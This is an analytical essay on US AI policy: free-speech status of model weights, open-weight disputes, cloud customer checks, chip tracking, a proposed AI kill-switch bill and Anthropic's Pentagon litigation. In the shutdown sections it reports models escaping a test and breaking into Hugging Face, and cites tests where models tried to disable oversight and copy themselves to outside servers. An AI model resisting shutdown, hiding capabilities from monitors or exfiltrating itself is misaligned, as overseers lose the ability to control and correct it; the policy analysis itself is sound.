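The judges in *Corley* said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would still be a novel. The comparison is weaker for model weights, since nobody composes a model's output the way a novelist composes each sentence. But the argument that weights are unprotected because people can't read them is also weak. Researchers exchange weights to study them, using instruments rather than reading them as a programmer reads code, and they publish weights to report scientific results. The same file can also be part of a weapon. When something is both expressive and functional, courts have usually asked what the government is trying to control, and *Junger* and *Corley* both point towards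 the intermediate test in the table below.

| Test | When a court might use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | Developers need permission before they publish | A justification strong enough to overcome a presumption against the rule, with clear criteria, a deadline and quick access to a judge |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on what the model may express | A compelling interest and no less restrictive way to serve it |
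| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule is aimed at what the weights do | A real harm that the rule would directly reduce without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| Commercial disclosure | A company must publish uncontroversial facts about its product | A reasonable connection to a legitimate interest and no undue burden |
| Rational basis | Weights are not speech | A rational reason for the rule |

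No American court appears to have ruled on the First Amendment status of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still called the question unclear in late October. Two 2025 decisions come close. In January the Supreme Court upheld the law that forced the sale of TikTok. It assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and relied on China's ability to collect data from American users. That reason would hardly support a ban on a Chinese model running on an American company's own machines, because the developer receives no data from it. In May a federal judge in Florida heard a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech.

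### A ban, a licence and a duty to test

A government could restrict the publication of model weights in several ways, with very different constitutional risks. It could ban publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. It could require a licence, so that a developer must test the model, submit the results and wait for approval. Or it could require the developer to test the model and report the results, but let the developer decide whether to publish.

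CDT expected a court to treat a licensing requirement as a prior restraint, because even a temporary refusal stops speech altogether. It thought requirements for risk assessments and disclosure would be easier to defend, especially if they concern a model's functions and not the opinions it may express. But a duty to report to the government before publication could look like an informal restraint if officials use the report to pressure the developer. In CDT's view, the government has the most freedom when it regulates a particular use, such as hiring, or punishes people who use a model to commit a crime.

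A duty to test therefore works as a licence if a bad result blocks publication. If the developer may publish whatever the result, the duty informs the public but does not stop a reckless release. A civil-liberties lawyer can learn more from a bill's wording on this point than from the word "testing" in its title. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though the legal status of weights is unclear. This seems prudent for supporters of licensing too, since a court could strike down a system without these protections just when they needed it.

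The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes avoiding compulsion by offering developers a bargain they could decline. Leading developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange for that protection, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

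### What the groups told NTIA in 2024

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) for advice on open-weight models. In February 2024 the agency invited public comment on the models' risks and benefits and on possible rules (NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024)). It received 362 comments, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. In a joint letter drafted by CDT and Mozilla, civil-society groups and academics warned against broad regulation based on speculative risks.

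In its own comments, CDT judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models and older technology. It found no evidence that open models added materially to the risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but said future models might. It asked the government to fund better tests and watch for models that do. In the meantime, it favoured protecting the places where an attacker needs outside help, such as DNA laboratories. Similarly, it thought employers, lenders and landlords should answer for bias under civil rights law.

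CDT also said that nobody should dismiss the fear of a rogue AI out of hand, but noted that the main arguments for it came from philosophers, were older than today's language models and had hardly changed since. The escapes of 2026 weaken that criticism, but they provide little evidence about open weights in particular, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were closed.

EPIC (2024) recommended neither open nor closed models. Openness lets outsiders check a model for bias, but it also helps people who want to get around the measures against bias. Open models are easier to assess independently than closed ones, but it is harder to assign liability for the harm they cause. EPIC told NTIA that its answer should depend partly on whether independent assessment or assigning liability was the bigger obstacle for regulators. This is a notably cool view of openness for a privacy group, and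 it shows that civil-liberties groups do not uniformly defend open models.

*Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) also discussed marginal risk and described openness as a gradient. In its July 2024 report, NTIA came close to CDT's position, recommending that the government monitor open models for new dangers but not restrict them for now.

### Mozilla's objections to SB 1047

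In August 2024 Mozilla, Hugging Face and the non-profit research group EleutherAI wrote to Senator Wiener about SB 1047. They are allies of the civil-liberties groups on this subject and have their own interest in open technology. Mozilla (2024) and its co-signatories praised CalCompute but objected that developers would have to give "reasonable assurance" about models that other people had modified. The bill's definition of that phrase mainly specified that it did not mean full or practical certainty. The signatories also thought the bill defined open source too narrowly, because many developers publish models with some legal or technical limits.

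They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They argued that a developer could control what users do only by watching them, which would reduce users' privacy. The privacy point is a good one, but the comparison works only for harms that people can already cause easily. A model that guided an amateur through making a pathogen would remove an obstacle, whereas a word processor doesn't make kidnapping any easier. As the bill went to the governor, Mozilla acknowledged improvements but still warned of harm to open-source developers, partly because the bill didn't require the regulator to raise the compute threshold as AI proved safe.

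### The dispute of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best-known open-weight models were Chinese. In June, a federal export directive had led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, and Dawn reports that this increased interest in models no one could withdraw. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, then came close to the best American models in performance at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

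The industry letter of 24 July responded to this. Its signatories argued that open weights encourage competition, let customers keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and allow many more people to find and fix weaknesses. They wanted targeted laws against unlawful copying and no "premature restrictions" on open models. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. The list Microsoft posted includes Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI but not EFF, the ACLU, CDT, EPIC, Access Now or Fight for the Future. Nearly all the signatories are businesses, so the absence of these civil-liberties groups is not evidence that they disagreed.

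On 18 June, before Kimi K3 appeared, EFF published a post about the export controls on Anthropic's closed models. EFF said that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns as the old restrictions on encryption, but acknowledged that models raise new questions and that cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations". The post did not mention open weights, though its reasoning could apply even more strongly to them, because a rule against publishing weights is more like the rule Bernstein challenged than an order to a company about its customers is.

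Amodei replied to the industry letter on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

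Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models in name while seeking to ban what makes them good. His article, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, appeared on Techdirt, a technology blog that often sides with digital-rights groups. He pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model. He called distillation a form of learning and thought it hypocritical of Anthropic to complain of theft after paying authors a large settlement over pirated books. He argued that restrictions would lead developers to build the next generation of software on foreign models.

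His criticism is strongest on distillation, where Anthropic has a direct commercial interest and a broad rule could cover ordinary research. It is weaker on safety tests, since passing one doesn't make a model less useful. Whether testing would amount to a ban depends on its cost and on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei doesn't explain in his post. Either way, the suspicion of self-interest is reasonable. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of their open competitors, and that critics such as the White House adviser David Sacks see a risk of regulatory capture.

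A ban on Chinese models would also be hard to carry out. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would apply to an American company running such a model on local servers, or to a version that an American start-up had improved. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks relayed by Slashdot, that the government could restrict its own purchases but could not really ban weights freely available on the internet. He said that trying to do so could also raise First Amendment issues. Amodei, Masnick and the letter's signatories agree on this question.

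### The safety reply

People who fear a catastrophe start from the fact that a company cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. Withholding a harmless model for a year deprives the public of a year's use, but no later discovery or court order can undo the release of a dangerous one. A closed model can also turn out to be dangerous, but its developer can fix the weakness an attacker found, close the attacker's account and, if necessary, switch the model off. Every copy of an open-weight model stays as capable as it was, and people may keep finding better ways to use it. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to prevent the harm, and a careful tester has to remove the model's refusals first, as an attacker would.

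The second part of the reply concerns defence. The industry letter's signatories say that broad access helps defenders, and the forensic work at Hugging Face is a good example. In his post for Anthropic, Amodei doubts that this holds in biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Vaccinating millions of people takes much longer than updating millions of computers, which software companies can do overnight.

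Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it, and also deal with catastrophic risks. This is slightly too strong, because a law could reduce the risk without restricting publication, for example by requiring DNA orders to be screened. But he is right about the hardest case, in which publishing one model would be enough to cause a catastrophe despite every other precaution. A law that guaranteed that model's publication would fail to deal with the risk.

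The strongest counterargument is that closed models are harder to control than this account suggests. CDT found that the safeguards on both open and closed models are fragile, and attackers can steal a company's weights. Developers in another country may also publish an equivalent model a few months later. These points reduce the benefit of keeping a model closed but don't eliminate it, since a few months may be enough time to prepare.

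### A model that helps with biological weapons

Suppose a new model can help people make a pathogen that starts a pandemic. Suppose also that 10,000 people want to do this, and that with existing tools each has a one-in-ten-million chance of succeeding in a given year. A closed version of the model has safeguards that stop 95% of them from getting help. All these numbers are invented. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks per year.

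| | Model raises the odds by 10% | Model raises the odds 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the model | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Closed model with safeguards | 0.001005 | 0.006 |
| Open-weight model | 0.0011 | 0.1 |

Compared with keeping the model closed, publishing the weights adds about one attack every 10,000 years in the first column and about one every 11 years in the second. A release is irreversible in both columns, so deciding whether to restrict it also requires an estimate of how much the model would help an attacker. If an equally helpful open model were already available, a second release would add almost no attacks in either column, and banning it would achieve almost nothing.

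With solid evidence for the second column, the government would have a strong case even under the strictest tests. Preventing mass death is a compelling interest, and in 1979 a US federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works for a similar reason. The developer could still propose something less restrictive, such as removing the dangerous knowledge before release. Amodei mentions early research on training methods that might make open models safer. A court would want to know whether the knowledge stays removed when someone retrains the model.

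Neither camp has published a precise standard of proof, but their arguments suggest what evidence would count. CDT's use of marginal risk calls for a comparison, and *Junger* requires harms that are "real, not merely conjectural". Researchers could give three groups of volunteers the same laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. One group would use the internet, another a closed model with its safeguards, and the third an open model whose refusals the researchers had removed. If the third group did much better than the other two, and an independent team got the same result, defenders of open models would find it hard to call the risk speculative. They could still object that laboratory tasks are only part of making and releasing a weapon.

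If the third group did no better, people who fear a catastrophe would have reason to accept the release of that model, though perhaps not of its successor. But they could object that a small trial misses rare successes. If the model gave each volunteer a 1% chance of completing the tasks, a group of 50 would produce no successes about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), yet the same chance would be alarming among thousands of would-be attackers. They would probably also want trials with more skilled people, and scores for each step instead of a single pass or fail.

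The evidence might itself be too dangerous to publish. CDT acknowledged that its view of the risks might be incomplete because it had no access to classified information. A judge could examine secret results in private, with the developer's experts present. This would be slower than letting an official decide, but harder to abuse. The order would still bind only people within the court's jurisdiction. The government abandoned its case against *The Progressive* after others published much of the same information. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

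## What enforcement would require: customer identification, chip tracking and shutdown orders

To enforce a legal limit on training compute, such as 10²⁷ FLOP, a government needs information from someone close to the chips, because nobody can see a training run from outside the building. The developer knows most about its own run but has the most reason to understate it. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, though not necessarily what they compute. A chip maker knows who bought its chips, but often not where they went next. Customer identification rules would use what cloud companies know, and chip tracking would show where chips go after they are sold. Officials would use a shutdown order later, to stop a model. The federal measures described here target hackers, smugglers and rogue models rather than breaches of a compute cap, but enforcing a cap would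 require many of the same tools.

### Records of who rents computing power

The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 required operators of computing clusters to collect personal information about their customers. Operators also had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken" under the rule for seven years and give them to the state attorney general or a new Frontier Model Division on request. EFF's *S.B. 1047* (2024), a letter requesting amendments, objects that the draft left unclear how these offices and other law enforcement agencies could demand the information. EFF feared "troublesome government control" over models that people use for lawful purposes. The clause it quotes supports the complaint, because it does not make clear whether a customer's identity documents count as records of actions taken.

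Keeping records on customers creates two dangers. Thieves can steal the records, and officials who can read them without a judge's permission could find out which newspaper is training a model on leaked documents, or which campaign group is building a tool to monitor the police.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed customer identification rules that covered only foreign customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), American cloud providers would have had to verify these customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the department whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, identifying the customer and disclosing the training run. The Secretary of Commerce could also have made providers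 refuse or restrict accounts from a particular country or person. The department relied on two executive orders and the emergency powers behind them for its legal authority, not on a new statute.

The department argued that attackers rent American servers under temporary registrations, do their damage and move on. Resellers may not know who their customers are, so investigators with a subpoena learn nothing. Someone who fears a catastrophe could make the same argument about a dangerous training run, and add that an investigation may come too late once the model exists. Some commenters on an earlier notice replied that capable attackers would evade the identity check. That is plausible for a small account, but a customer with a $100 million bill would find it hard to stay anonymous.

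The Global Network Initiative, whose members include companies and non-profits, opposed the approach. Its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) predicts that the proposal would create large stores of personal data, and that these would attract government orders and hackers. It also argues that the duty to report training runs conflicts with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars providers from giving a government information about a customer without legal process. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) also warns of a threat to free speech, though the group campaigns for consumer choice and innovation.

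The objection is strongest for the parts of the proposal that were least related to AI. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the definition of cloud services included content delivery networks, proxy services and the services that translate web addresses. A foreign dissident who used an American proxy to hide from her own government might therefore have had to identify herself to the proxy's operator.

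The proposal stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that the proposal's AI provisions relied on.

Export law has since introduced customer checks. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a Commerce rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. That amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters must obtain information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in those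 countries owns or controls a customer. If the data centre refuses, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use. The government doesn't keep a central file of customers under the rule, but exporters must be able to produce the information they obtained.

Officials can't show a judge grounds for suspicion about a run they have never heard of, so a warrant requirement alone would not reconcile the two sides. A law could solve this by requiring the cloud company to report that a run above a high threshold exists, without naming the customer, and requiring officials to get a court order to learn the name. The company would delete the identity file a few months after the run unless a judge extended the period. This would give a regulator early notice of every large run and keep most names out of government hands.

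In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, considers a different design, in which providers are exempt from identity checks if they run a programme to deter abuse, perhaps through a consortium. Providers would keep fewer identity files, but they might monitor customers more closely to look for abuse.

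### Chips that report their location

The Chip Security Act would help the government find out whether exported AI chips have ended up in China or another forbidden destination. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that, by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The defence bill still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

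The June 2026 version, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among periodic audits at the data centre, periodic attestations by a trusted company, and location checks by "ping". In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer in its place.

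A ping shows a chip's approximate location but not what it is computing. But the department may keep a record of the location and "current end-user" of every covered chip abroad, and may require anyone involved in making, selling or distributing the chips to supply the details. The June text relies on existing export law for its penalties, sets no date for deleting the record and requires no court order to consult it. The text exempts chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres.

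EFF's letter concerned cloud customers, so only part of its argument applies to chip tracking. A record of each chip's "end-user" is an inventory of industrial equipment if the term means the company that runs the data centre, but it becomes a register of customers if officials come to read the term as whoever rents the chip. Defining "end-user" in the statute would prevent this.

Nvidia has framed the dispute as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The safety group CAIS Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. That overstates the June wording, which provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch or a geofence, a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. This wording does not bar the Secretary from requiring either, and the same list preserves the Secretary's other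 enforcement powers. Congress could satisfy both Nvidia and the CAIS Action Fund by writing "the Secretary may not require" instead.

The Semiconductor Industry Association also doubted that tracking would work, and in March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Soon afterwards, Eastland reports, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign firms that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for American government audits. Tracking required by contract might not be subject to the privacy limits Congress writes into the bill.

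The cost to the government would be modest. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version of the bill a House committee approved in March would require ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

Some supporters hope to use the records for more than catching smugglers. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wants the record of locations and end-users to be compulsory because it could later help verify an AI treaty. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, also wants random inspections, since a company that knows the date can move its chips first. Both suggestions make sense for someone who wants an enforceable pause, but to a privacy lawyer they show how a government record created for one purpose acquires another. Congress could limit the record to export enforcement and require a new vote before anyone used it for a treaty.

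### The power to switch off a model

SB 1047's March draft also required cluster operators to be able to shut down a model, and EFF objected that the draft did not specify when officials could demand a shutdown. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the U.S. House draft by Representatives Lieu and Moran, is more specific. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. Its duties apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. But the Secretary of Homeland Security must revisit these definitions every year, so an administration could lower the thresholds without a vote in Congress.

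Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off its users and suspend individual accounts. The Secretary, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". Such an incident could be any of the following, outside structured testing:

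- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The loss-of-control clause can apply even when there is no harm. Software often does things its developer did not intend, and the bill's examples, such as behaviour against instructions in a "high-stakes context", narrow the clause only slightly. EFF asked of the early SB 1047 draft who decides and by what metric, and the same question applies here.

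The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, the incident that made it famous. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to that breach, but the models involved were in a test, and at least one was not available to customers. The government could argue that a test stops being structured once the models leave the controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that a company has duties only for technology it offers to third parties. A shutdown order also could not recall an open-weight model from people who had already downloaded it.

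A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days of fines would total $500 million, the annual revenue at which the bill starts to apply to a company. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

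Users have fewer protections. The Secretary may identify an account, a user or a "use pattern" that poses a risk of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, and an order may include suspending it. A company's terms can forbid speech that the government couldn't punish. The bill lets the company appeal but not the user, who receives notice only "to the extent practicable". The company must also preserve telemetry (records of how the system behaved), and the bill doesn't exclude users' conversations from these records or require the records to be deleted eventually. Government inspectors may review the telemetry, but the public couldn't use freedom-of-information laws to obtain non-public material that the company submits. Congress would receive a report on each order.

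Supporters reply that nobody can wait for a judge while a system is doing damage. In the statement from Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. The office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. The poll result concerns what companies must be able to do. A civil-liberties group could support that requirement and still oppose the Secretary's power to order a shutdown.

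The bill does improve on the Commerce Department's June 2026 order, which restricted two Anthropic models under export law (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the public saw no threshold, technical finding, way to contest the order or independent review. Lieu and Moran's bill would provide a list of triggers and access to a court.

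Existing emergency procedures offer a way to meet the remaining objection. An order could take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it, with the government bearing the burden of proof. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) says regulators should first let the company fix the problem, then restrict the dangerous function or limit access, and shut the model down only as a last resort. The bill similarly requires an order to be "proportionate", but does not require the narrowest measure that would work. Officials should need a court order to suspend a particular person's account, and that person should be able to challenge it. Waiting for the order would do little harm, because the company could still suspend the account on its own.

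### A laboratory and a frontier developer

Suppose a university laboratory in Toronto rents 64 chips from an American cloud company for 30 days, and an American developer rents 25,000 chips for 120 days. All the chips are in the United States. Each carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is realistic for an H100, and rents for an assumed $2 per hour.

Training compute = chips × operations per second × seconds

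The laboratory's run uses about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP and costs about $92,000, while the developer's uses about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and costs $144 million. The laboratory would have to run its chips for about 128 years to use as much compute as the developer's run.

| Measure | Toronto laboratory | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 identity check | Caught, because it is foreign | Not caught |
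| Identity check above 10²⁵ FLOP | Not caught | Caught |
| November 2026 export rule | Not caught, because the chips are in the US | Not caught, for the same reason |
| Chip Security Act | Not caught, for the same reason | Not caught, for the same reason |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not caught | Caught if it sells access and earns enough |

The identity check Commerce proposed in 2024 would have created a file on the laboratory but not on the frontier developer. American customers would probably have had to give some information too, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking.

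If both customers rented chips in Norway instead, the data centre might have to ask each about its owners, regardless of the size of the rental. At the same speed, 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so the export rule also applies to data centres far too small for frontier training.

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP removes most of the privacy objection, because hardly any individual or campaign group could afford to cross it. But a developer could divide a training run among enough cloud companies that each would see less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training across separate sites is slower and harder, but a determined developer might accept that. The government could respond by lowering the threshold to 10²⁴, which would cover many more customers, or by making cloud companies pool their records, which would create the central register that privacy groups fear.

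### Proof without the records

Cryptography offers a possible way around this choice. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A cryptographic commitment locks a number so that nobody can read it or change it later, and with some kinds of commitment anyone can add the locked numbers together without opening them. A system for checking a compute cap could combine these tools:

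1. A trusted body checks each developer's identity once and issues a single credential, which cloud companies can verify without learning the developer's name.
2. Each cloud company measures how much computing the credential's holder uses and publishes the figure in locked form.
3. The regulator adds the locked figures.
4. The developer proves that the total is below the cap.

If three companies recorded 4 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵, but the regulator would learn only that it was below 10²⁶. If the developer could not prove this, the regulator would ask a judge for the name. Splitting a run among eleven companies would not help the developer.

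Location checks could work in a similar way, by proving that a chip is outside every forbidden country instead of reporting its position. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows this because it accepts any mechanism that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

An ordinary computer can do the arithmetic easily, but it is hard to make sure that the figures are complete. The proof covers only the computing that someone measured, so it would miss a developer that used its own unregistered chips or a cloud company that helped it cheat. Finding the hardware would still require inspectors or chip tracking. Proving that a run trained the model the developer describes would be much harder, because with present methods such a proof takes far more computing than the run itself.

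The body that issues the credentials would still have to check identities, and it would need the same warrant rules and deletion dates as a cloud company. For an American law, Congress might find it simpler to set a high threshold and require a court order. Locked figures could be more useful in a treaty with China, since neither government is likely to let the other read its companies' customer files.

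## Government coercion of AI developers, and AI-assisted surveillance

In 2026 the federal government was a customer, a regulator and a court opponent of the AI developer Anthropic. A government regulates when it sets a general rule for every company in the same position, and it bargains when it buys on terms it likes or spends its money elsewhere. It punishes a company for refusing its terms when it makes the company lose more than the sale.

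Government punishment of an AI developer raises two constitutional questions. The First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate against protected speech. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that to win a retaliation claim, a company must show that its speech was a substantial or motivating factor behind a material harm. The Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected liberty or property interest. Bargaining can also become punishment. In 1996 the Supreme Court confirmed that a government may not deny someone a benefit because of their speech, even if they had no right to the benefit.

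### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human decision. These limits were already in force when the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

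In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. Up to this point the Pentagon was negotiating for a term it wanted from every seller.

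On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and stop other agencies and the Pentagon's partners from working with it. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

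Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes.

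The Pentagon had a serious argument for buying a different model. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the department had found itself dependent on a provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Elected governments answer for their wars, and soldiers need to know that their tools will work. Hegseth had also told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. But the argument doesn't explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for its own payroll. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, possibly many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

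### What the groups told the courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because federal law requires challenges under the two statutes to go to different courts. EFF supported the company in both cases, together with the free-speech group FIRE, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology-industry coalition Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. They filed one brief in Washington in March and another in California on 17 June.

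In the California brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), the groups make two free-speech arguments. First, they argue that Claude's safeguards are expressive because people at Anthropic chose the data and principles that shape the model's answers, much as editors choose what to print. On this view, a demand to remove the safeguards compels the company to speak. Second, they argue that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. They note that Hegseth criticised the company's "ideological whims" and promised a "more patriotic" service, and that Michael complained in a formal memorandum that the company had taken the dispute to the public.

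The retaliation argument fits the facts better than the compelled-speech argument, because the two disputed restrictions were contract clauses that the Pentagon could have broken without Anthropic changing any of Claude's answers. The compelled-speech argument would also reach far beyond this case. If the First Amendment stops a government from ordering a developer to remove safeguards, it may also stop a legislature from ordering a developer to add them. The groups cite a law review article suggesting that a duty to train models on particular principles could count as compelled speech. People who want mandatory safety training therefore have reason to hope that Anthropic wins on retaliation alone.

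In a separate brief filed in Washington in March, ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the military and other agencies collect, and how AI tools could use it to invade privacy, discourage speech and profile people unfairly. They argue that existing law does not protect Americans from these harms, which is why Anthropic's public case for strict limits matters.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Such a broad coalition is good evidence of alarm about the sanctions, but many of its members would disagree with one another about almost any AI safety bill.

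### Two rulings on the same facts

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, but on 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 supply chain law about manipulation by "any person" |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
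| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Justified by urgency, and any error under the statute was harmless |
| Result | The designation and the wider ban are unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Both results can stand because the statutes differ, but the judges disagree more sharply about the facts. In Washington the government relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had examined a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the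 problem. She also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the sanctions and told the company "we are very close here", which seems inconsistent with suspecting it of sabotage.

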